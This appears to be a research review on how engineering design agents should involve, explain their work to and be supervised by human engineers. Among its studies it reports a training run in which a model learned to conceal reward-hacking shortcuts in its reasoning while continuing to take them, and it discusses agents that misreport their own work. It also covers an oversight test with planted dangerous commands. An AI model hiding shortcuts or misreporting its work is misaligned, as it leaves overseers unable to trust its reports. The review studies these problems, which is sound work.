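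No controlled experiment of this kind with design engineers appears to exist. *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It observed people as they learned to use AI design tools. Seven of them, mostly mechanical engineers, designed an engine bracket with software that generates shapes from the loads and limits the user enters. Only one submitted a bracket that met both the strength and the shape requirements.

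The designers often could not tell whether an odd feature was deliberate or a glitch. One doubted the software's claim that a thin bracket had a safety factor of five, meaning it could carry five times its expected load. The bracket this designer submitted was indeed too weak. Another noticed that a bolt might not fit but accepted the design anyway.

Many of the designers had entered the loads or the size limits incorrectly. A safety factor is meaningful only for the loads used to calculate it, so an agent should list those loads beside the number. The study shows where engineers get stuck, but it didn't test better explanations, so it can't show how much they would have helped.

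### Whether the explanation is true to what the agent did

An agent's explanation may justify its proposal or describe how the agent arrived at it. Kim and colleagues point out that LLMs usually give justifications, which do not necessarily reflect how the model produced the answer. A justification can still be sound when it does not reflect that process. The suction-head calculation is correct or incorrect whether or not the agent used it to choose the pump.

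An agent's description of its work has to match what it did. If the agent reports that it compared three meshes but ran only one, the engineer will trust the computed stress more than the evidence justifies. *ReUseIt* (2025), a small study of web agents, also found that users' trust could collapse when the agent misreported its own behaviour.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but training can make this text less informative to an engineer who checks the agent's report against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

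Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

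This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages do not apply to Gemini 4 Argon or any engineering agent. The mechanism could still matter to a firm that trains its own agent. If reviewers give lower scores to reports that admit an unverified assumption, training on those scores could teach the agent to admit fewer assumptions while making just as many. The firm should reward an agent for disclosing a gap and judge the design's quality separately.

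### What the engineer can check

An engineer can confirm most of a handoff report with the files, the tool logs or an independent calculation.

| Part of the report | Check it against | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The approved brief or standard | Whether the limit is sensible |
| Input values | Drawings and data sheets | Whether those documents are current |
| Calculated result | A hand calculation, or a rerun in a verified tool | Whether the agent considered every operating condition |
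| Tests the agent ran | Tool logs | Whether the tests could have revealed the error |
| Rejected options | Saved designs and simulation runs | Whether a better option exists |
| Reason for a choice | The facts it relies on | Whether it was the agent's actual reason |
| Confidence | The agent's record on similar tasks | Whether this case is similar enough |

The agent's actual reason for rejecting an option is the hardest part of its explanation to confirm, but the engineer often doesn't need it. For example, the agent said it rejected lowering pump A because the floor was too close. If the drawing shows the floor 0.6 m below the pump, the option is impossible, whatever the agent's actual reason was. The actual reason matters more when the engineer has to predict what the agent will do on the next job.

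Missing assumptions are harder to catch than false ones, because the engineer has nothing to look up. A program can help by comparing every number in the agent's scripts with the project documents and listing any number without a source. In the pump example, it would flag the air pressure but not the 60 °C, which has a source even though it is the wrong temperature for the flush.

The logs have to be complete and easy to search. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require a link from every file to the step that produced it, along with that step's inputs, the program's output, the time and a checksum (a short code that reveals whether the file has changed since). The software that runs the tools should write this log, so that the agent cannot leave anything out. In a test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) found that a clearer view of an agent's log saved 59 seconds on questions about how the agent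 had spent its time and 74 seconds on questions about the files it had produced.

Even then, few reviewers will read a whole log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. The software can therefore copy the finished files, the tests and their results from the log into the handoff report. This would fill in the part that agents most often left incomplete in ImpasseBench, leaving the agent to write only the question, the assumptions and the reasons.

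## Whether designing with experts gives better results

A person and an AI sometimes do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. This happened in the beer-review experiment when people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. If engineers and agents reliably achieved complementarity, an agent would have good reason to involve an engineer in most design decisions.

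To test for complementarity, researchers have to measure the person, the AI and the pair on the same task. They can then make three comparisons:

- The pair against the person alone shows whether the AI helps the person.
- The pair against the AI alone shows whether the person improves on what the AI would have done.
- The pair against the better of the two shows whether there is complementarity.

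For a deferral rule, the comparison with the AI alone usually matters most, because the agent could carry on without asking. The comparison with the person alone matters more when the law requires a licensed engineer to direct the work. Many studies allow only one of these comparisons. At GKN, for example, no engineer did the task without the agent.

### How one experiment can support opposite conclusions

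Suppose an engineer and an agent each predict whether 100 bracket designs will pass a load test.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer right | 62 | 8 |
| Engineer wrong | 23 | 7 |

Working alone, the engineer judges 70 designs correctly and the agent 85. The only answers are pass and fail, so they disagree on the 31 designs that exactly one of them gets wrong.

Suppose the engineer sees the agent's prediction and makes the final decision. If the engineer keeps every answer on which they agree and settles 18 of the 31 disagreements correctly, the pair is right about 62 + 18 = 80 designs. A researcher could correctly report either that AI raised the engineer's accuracy by 10 percentage points or that adding an engineer lowered the agent's accuracy by 5 points.

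An engineer who always accepted the agent's answer would settle 23 of the 31 disagreements correctly. The pair therefore beats the agent alone only if the engineer settles more than 23 of them correctly, or 74%. More generally, if only the agent is right in a share a of cases and only the engineer in a share e, the engineer has to settle more than

a/(a + e)

of the disagreements correctly. The most the pair could score here is 93, by settling all of them correctly.

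Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which can be misleading in engineering. Suppose that passing a weak bracket wastes 40 hours and rejecting a sound one wastes 4. If 10 of the agent's 15 mistakes are weak brackets that it passed, its mistakes waste 420 hours. If the pair makes 20 mistakes but only 4 are weak brackets that it passed, its mistakes waste 224 hours, about half as many, even though the pair is less accurate.

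### The average result across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary). A positive value means the pair did better.

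| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, for tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 |
| Same, for tasks that involve creating | +0.19 |
| Same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to trust it.

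In the deciding tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, much as an engineer does when approving or rejecting a finished design. In the creating tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creating tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. This difference gives some support to involving an engineer while the concept is still open, rather than only at the end.

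In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the person and the AI the parts of the task that each does better. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division of work in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to show a benefit.

The average is a poor guide to any particular design project, because results varied widely between experiments and nearly all of the experiments predate current agents. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither the human nor the AI can do alone. An agent that can't finish a bracket without a load case that only the engineer knows has such a task, so the negative average is not a reason for it to stop asking for missing facts.

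### Design teams with AI teammates

Engineering researchers have also tested AI in design teams, often by changing the problem halfway through to see how well the teams adapt. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), Zhang, Raina and colleagues had teams design trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in many bridges, and gave some teams help from a deep-learning system. The AI improved the results of weak teams before the problem changed, but it worsened the results of strong teams both before and after the change.

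Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the work, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, adds that teams with AI led at first, but the human-only teams later caught up or overtook them. It says mental overload and misplaced confidence harmed the strong teams, giving them an "illusion of success".

This partly conflicts with the meta-analysis, in which people who were better than the AI tended to gain from working with it. One possible reason is that a design team has to coordinate its members as well as judge suggestions. A strong team may already divide the work well, and an extra source of proposals can disrupt that.

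How the AI is connected to the team also seems to matter. In a 2022 experiment, *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams*, teams with suitably connected AI assistants coordinated and performed better, and adapted better to disruptions.

In those experiments, AI assisted a human team, but in *Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) it replaced some of the team's members. Teams of five people, or of three people and two AI teammates, designed a fleet of delivery drones and its operations. The AI teammates could volunteer contributions as well as respond to requests. Midway through, the researchers changed the design constraints without warning.

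After the change, the two kinds of team performed similarly, although the mixed teams had more trouble coordinating and communicating. A firm could benefit from using two fewer people even if the design is no better. But those two people might have known something the brief leaves out, and an experiment whose brief contains everything relevant can't measure that loss.

Some of the trouble with coordination may come from how people behave around an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. In 12 teams, two members believed the third was an AI called Alice, but "Alice" was an experienced experimenter. These teams got through fewer rings than ten teams whose third member was new to the task and known to be human. The people working with "Alice" also spoke less and made more control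 movements. Steering is very different from design, but the result suggests that a capable AI teammate could make a team perform worse if people stop talking to each other.

### Questions that helped mechanical designers

*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that expert questions can improve a mechanical design. It repeats the engine-bracket task from a 2023 study by Gmeiner and colleagues, in which most designers failed to meet the requirements. Some designers in the earlier study accepted results they were unhappy with because they couldn't work out how to correct the software.

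In the new study, 20 people with mechanical engineering backgrounds used the same kind of software. They knew the ordinary version of the program but had never used its shape-generating feature. Fifteen of them heard advice from what they thought was an AI agent. The advice actually came from a person who watched their screen, listened to them think aloud and typed messages that a computer voice read out.

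The study compared three kinds of support. One agent only asked questions, even when replying to a designer's question. A second encouraged designers to plan and to sketch the forces, and also gave suggestions and direct answers. The third kind of support came from experts at Autodesk, which makes the software. They could help however they preferred, except by telling the designer what to do. Each finished bracket could earn five points, one each for strength, correct loads, reasonable mass, clear bolt holes and size.

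| Support | Average score | Strong enough | Loads correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.0 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Autodesk experts' own approach | 3.4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| None | 1.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With five people in each group, the differences between the kinds of support could easily be due to chance. The difference between support and no support is much more convincing, because every designer without support scored one point.

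Several of the useful questions prompted designers to apply things they already knew. When the agent asked how the bolt clearances would affect assembly and servicing, one designer realised that a socket wrench would not fit and made room for one. Another had applied the forces to the wrong side of the bracket and corrected this after the agent asked which side held the engine's weight. A designer who was already doing well remembered that a ship's engine mount must also withstand sideways loads.

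Questions could also do harm. The agent later asked the designer who had corrected the forces what would happen if the loads were wrong. The designer began to doubt a correct setting and changed it for the worse. Another designer had mistakenly cancelled out the force on the bracket. When the agent asked why, the designer explained the choice and became more convinced that it was right. Two designers kept faulty loads even after the agent that made suggestions pointed them out.

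This is a reason for an engineering agent to ask about a specific physical situation rather than express vague doubt. The designer can check the answer to "Which side carries the engine?" but learns little from "What if the loads are wrong?" except that something may be wrong.

The study is about AI support, but it measured help from people. Gmeiner and colleagues had a researcher who knew the common mistakes in this task play two of the agents, and specialists play the third. The results show that a knowledgeable person can greatly improve what a newcomer makes with a design tool. They leave open whether an LLM could ask equally good questions, or whether an experienced designer would gain as much.

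### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

A much larger experiment covered an earlier stage of product development. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, which makes household and personal-care products. They spent a working day on real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

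People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs working without it. AI also made the proposals more balanced. Without it, technical staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones.

The AI mainly improved the ideas people generated. It did not make them much better at choosing between ideas, where human judgement still added value. This fits the meta-analysis, in which pairs did better at creating than at deciding.

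No group consisted of AI alone, so the experiment can't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have proposed. Independent evaluators also rated written proposals rather than finished products, so they could have rated a detergent bottle highly even if it would leak once made. The experiment does suggest that an engineer with an agent may need a colleague less often for general knowledge of another field. The engineer would still need colleagues for knowledge of the company's own equipment, such as the fact that the filling line can't handle a bottle taller than 300 mm.

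### When another agent can supervise

Some of an expert's help, such as noticing that a designer is stuck on one approach, may not require a person. *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) tested this on the design of a battery pack. The goal was to store as much charge as possible, with a minimum of 50 amp-hours (Ah), in a pack that supplied 400 volts and a steady 48 amps, stayed at or below 60 °C and fit in a space of 1,000 × 1,000 × 250 mm.

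The title refers to a character in *The Simpsons* and to the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a simple method in which an agent keeps trying until its work passes an outside check. In this study, a program calculated each design's size, temperature and electrical performance, and the agent could make up to 30 attempts. The researchers compared this loop with two extensions. In one, the agent also received a summary of its progress and had to identify what was limiting the design. In the other, a separate agent read the summary, assessed the progress and suggested a strategy for the next attempt. The researchers ran each of the three versions 30 times.

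| Version | Mean capacity | Median capacity | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 72 Ah | 62.5 Ah | 9.1 |
| Agent monitors itself | 106 Ah | 100 Ah | 9.1 |
| Second agent supervises | 141 Ah | 160 Ah | 9.4 |

Supervision almost doubled the average capacity without significantly increasing the number of attempts. The likely reason is how the agents dealt with overheating. A cell carrying a current I produces heat at a rate of I²R, where R is its internal resistance. With 20 cells in parallel, each carries 2.4 of the 48 amps. With 60 in parallel, each carries 0.8 amps and produces a ninth of the heat, while the capacity rises from 50 to 150 Ah. The simple loop more often cooled the pack by spacing the cells further apart, which left less room for more cells.

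Both agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the supervisor had no extra information about the battery. A second look at the same information was enough to improve the design. When an agent is making little progress on a well-defined objective, a firm could therefore have another agent review the work before interrupting an engineer.

The experiment included no human supervisor, so it doesn't show whether a human or an agent would supervise better. It also gave the agents a complete objective, which real briefs often lack. The most common final design under supervision had 8,100 cells, which alone would weigh about 365 kg at roughly 45 g each. The brief set no limit on mass, so the pack still counted as a success. An engineer who knew that the pack was for a small boat would have objected, but another agent with the same brief would have had no reason to.

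A supervising agent can handle some escalations that arise because the first agent is stuck. But it can't supply a fact that neither agent has, choose between goals on a customer's behalf, or give consent that only a person can give. Two agents that share a model may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

### What stronger models change

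As agents improve, it becomes harder for an engineer to improve on their answers by judging them. Suppose the agent in the bracket example becomes right on 95 of the 100 designs while the engineer is still right on 70. If the agent alone is right on 27 designs and the engineer alone on 2, the engineer has to settle more than 93% of their disagreements correctly to do better than the agent, up from 74%.

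People may also check a better AI less carefully. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI assistant was. Recruiters whose assistant was about 75% accurate did better than those whose assistant was about 85% accurate. The group with the less accurate assistant spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while the other group worked faster and delegated more.

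Agents can now beat experts at some of the judgement involved in research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model or person being tested decides which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carries them out for everyone, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

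The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled about every 15 months.

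Engineers face a similar task when they decide which simulation or test to run next. If the result also holds in engineering, an agent should seldom interrupt an engineer just to ask which of two simulations would be more informative. It may well not hold, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. A fatigue test on a real bracket can take weeks, and it may apply the wrong load.

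The experts also had to design their experiments without AI help, so TasteVal compares a person alone with an AI alone. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might have done better than either, or worse than Opus 5.5 alone.

Every attempt also began with a problem someone else had chosen. Choosing the problem is a different kind of decision, and AI companies seem to leave it to people. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment in which the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

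Skill at choosing experiments doesn't make up for a missing fact. On Yang and Wang's design briefs, Opus 5.5 twice guessed a load it could have asked about. An expert who is slower at choosing experiments may still be the only person who knows the load.

### Testing the case for involving an expert

The claim that involving an expert improves a design assumes that the expert knows something the agent doesn't, that the agent elicits it, that the expert judges the proposal correctly, and that the improvement is worth the delay.

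There is good evidence that people often have information an agent needs. In HiL-Bench, models passed far fewer tasks when they had to ask for missing information than when they had all of it from the start. The researchers planted those gaps, but similar ones occur in ordinary work. In the real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, about half of the useful requirements users added later could only have come from the user. No comparable figures exist for physical design, but facts such as how a workshop cleans its pumps are at least as likely to be missing from the files. The evidence that experts are better than agents at design in general is weaker, and it will probably weaken further as models improve.

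Some agents are much better than others at drawing out the information. ProCAD's questions about dimensions greatly reduced errors in the finished parts, and in the engine-bracket study, a well-chosen question could bring out a lot from the hidden helpers. But agents still miss gaps, so they don't always ask the expert for the information they need. A firm can partly make up for this by having the engineer review the agent's assumptions before work on the concept starts.

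The evidence that people judge proposals correctly is weakest. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) studied 100 mechanical engineering students improving trusses. For each of 20 problems, a student chose a change, saw an AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

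Students gained five points for each good change and lost five for each bad one. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, they averaged −36 points in one group and −34 in the other, so only about a third of their choices were good. Yet on average they rated their own ability only a little below neutral. More competent students got significantly better final scores only with the inaccurate AI, which suggests that a designer's skill matters most when the AI is often wrong.

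People also find it hard to learn from experience how far to trust an AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that designers changed their view of the AI after it performed badly but not after it performed well. They lost confidence in themselves when the AI's accuracy changed, even if it had improved.

Experienced engineers may well do better than students on products they know, but AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, which draws on tests in health care, reports that even experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them. Experts can also disagree about what makes a good proposal. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals, looking for cases where experienced researchers agreed on which was better, but it estimates that researchers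 would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

An agent can often avoid relying on this kind of judgement by asking for a fact, such as the flush temperature in the better pump report, instead of a verdict.

Whether consulting an expert saves more time than it takes depends on how often the expert knows something the agent needs, the agent asks for it, and the expert answers correctly. Suppose that in 30% of projects an expert knows a fact without which the agent would waste 40 hours. If the agent asks for the fact 60% of the time and the expert answers correctly 90% of the time, consulting the expert saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 40, or about 6.5 hours per project. But if the expert also reviews the finished design and wrongly sends back a good one in 10% of projects, wasting 20 hours each time, the review adds an average of 2 hours per project. Involving the expert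 then saves time overall only if the expert's own time and any waiting total less than 4.5 hours per project.

If the agent asks for the fact only 20% of the time, the saving falls to 2.2 hours, and the mistaken reviews cancel out nearly all of it. In this example, better questions would do more for the firm than more reviews. The experiments on design teams don't provide the figures for a real calculation, because they measure design quality but not how often an expert's contribution prevents expensive rework.

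## What supervision costs the engineer

The time an engineer spends on an agent is easy to underestimate because supervision places five demands on the engineer, some of which never appear on a time sheet.

| Cost | When it arises | How a firm could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | When an agent escalates | Minutes per answer |
| Recovering from the interruption | After each answer | Minutes until the engineer is back at their own work |
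| Reviewing output | When an agent finishes a stage | Minutes per design |
| Staying alert | All the time | Share of planted errors that the engineer catches |
| Losing skill | Over years | Results on the same work without an agent |

### One engineer and eight agents

Suppose an engineer supervises eight agents, and each asks six questions a day. The engineer spends 8 minutes reading and answering each question and another 12 getting back into the interrupted work. At 20 minutes each, the 48 questions take 16 hours a day.

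If half of the questions were needless and the agents stopped asking them, the other 24 would still take the engineer eight hours, leaving no time to review a design or do any engineering. The agents' Ask-F1 score would be perfect, because it measures whether they ask about real blockers and nothing else, and does not count the engineer's hours.

Each of the 24 questions may still pass the basic test for asking, since spending 20 minutes on an answer is better than risking a 40-hour mistake. But that test is sufficient only while the engineer has time to spare. Once the day is full, answering one question means leaving another unanswered, so the agents need a shared queue that ranks questions by expected loss per minute of the engineer's time, largest first.

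### How people supervise coding agents

The largest body of data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from the user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

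The likely explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. Some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing the default setting, which requires them to approve each action. The data also do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

The study's fuller list of reasons for stopping gives some idea of which demands on people an agent could avoid:

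| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
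| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent with more access could probably gather some of the diagnostic information itself. For example, it might read the test rig's data directly instead of having an engineer copy out the readings. Choices between approaches are harder to hand to the agent, because many depend on what the user wants.

These figures cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many of these users were probably working alongside a single agent. The figures may not apply to an engineer supervising eight agents that work for hours.

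### When output grows faster than review

At one software company, AI roughly doubled the number of changes each reviewer had to handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the product.

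The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to AI. Total output per developer rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, but the researchers could not determine how much of the remaining increase was due to AI.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
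|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that went through without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so roughly nine times as many went through without it. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra changes by approving more of them without comment.

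The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that counting reversals misses many defects and maintenance problems. The same measure would be even weaker for a physical product, where a fatigue crack may take years to appear.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

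AI tools also increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, and by a cumulative 180% once developers also had autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, this led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

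Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula with this elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. But if human effort also rises by 20%, output rises by 47%. In a design office with these proportions, freeing an hour of an engineer's time would do more than adding another agent.

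### Whether people notice the cost

Engineers may misjudge how much time supervision takes. In an early 2025 trial, the evaluator METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later METR survey report (2026).

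The slowdown appears to have ended. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Neither estimate rules out zero effect, and METR considers both unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the largest gains.

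Some developers also struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. An engineer with several agents would have the same difficulty. The error in people's own estimates is probably the more lasting finding. It suggests that a firm should log the time its engineers spend answering agents and reviewing their work, rather than ask them whether the agents help.

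### Mental workload

An hour of checking may tire an engineer more than an hour of designing, so time is only part of the workload. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviews 39 studies published up to the end of 2024. It discusses six on mental load, and their results are mixed. Three found that AI assistants reduced it and two found no difference. The sixth found no difference in overall load but more frustration among students who used ChatGPT than among those who used a web browser. The studies differed in their tasks, tools and participants. They tested assistants that wrote code on request, so they reveal little about supervising agents that work alone.

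Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, studied the question outside the laboratory. For four days in 2025, 21 developers at the software company SAP wrote down each task, whether they used AI and how demanding the task felt, while a wristband recorded their pulse, skin temperature and sweating. Both AI use and the kind of task were related to how demanding the work felt. The wristband added little information, so a firm will still have to ask its engineers to find out how tired they are.

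How an agent involves a person may matter more than whether it does. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran the whole task and asked the person for preferences, creative ideas, knowledge or permission. In the comparison condition, the person directed the same model. Each of the 32 participants tried both arrangements on either a travel plan or a story outline.

| Task | Measure | Person directs | Agent calls on the person |
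|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | Accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Story outline | Quality score | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Story outline | Mental effort | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort on the story fell by about 20%. It also fell on the travel plan, but that drop was not statistically significant. These results are encouraging for selective escalation, although the sessions lasted only 15 minutes and nobody had to divide their attention between agents.

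Hardly any comparable measurements exist for mechanical, civil or chip engineers. In their GKN study, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues suggest, based on reports from software engineering, that agents might take over the satisfying small problems and leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role. Both GKN engineers found the agent's actions easy to follow, but the study did not measure their workload.

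### Approval by habit

Some of the problem is much older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that when designers automate an industrial process as far as they can, the operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching because they cannot keep their attention for long on something that almost never goes wrong. They also get worse at taking over because they no longer practise the work, and the failures they have to handle are the unusual ones, which need the most skill.

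Later experiments studied automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less than they should. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. People missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but they caught failures well when monitoring was their only task. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. An engineer who does design work while eight usually reliable agents run in the background is in the situation that produces complacency.

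Recent data on coding agents are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests for individual actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring.

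Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Loss of vigilance would produce such a drop, though some of it may reflect who reaches 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

Anthropic also ran the commands past auto mode, a feature in which a separate program checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. Adding the human would have helped very little:

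| | Human refused | Human approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If people and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so the commands that auto mode missed may also have been harder for people to spot.

Anthropic sells this product and has an interest in longer autonomous runs. An engineer guarding a real project would probably do better than the testers, who were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

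People examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users surely rejected some of those plans over taste rather than because they had caught an error. Even so, the rejections show that people were reading the plans and forming a view of them, which an approval gate depends on.

### Losing the skill to supervise

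Bainbridge also worried that skills would fade, which is harder to measure because it takes years. Agents have already changed what people practise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues think engineers can do without some of this. They distinguish dexterity, such as knowing a program's commands and file formats, from judgement, such as knowing whether a result makes physical sense. They argue that the agent can take over the dexterity, but warn that firms may stop paying for engineers to develop judgement.

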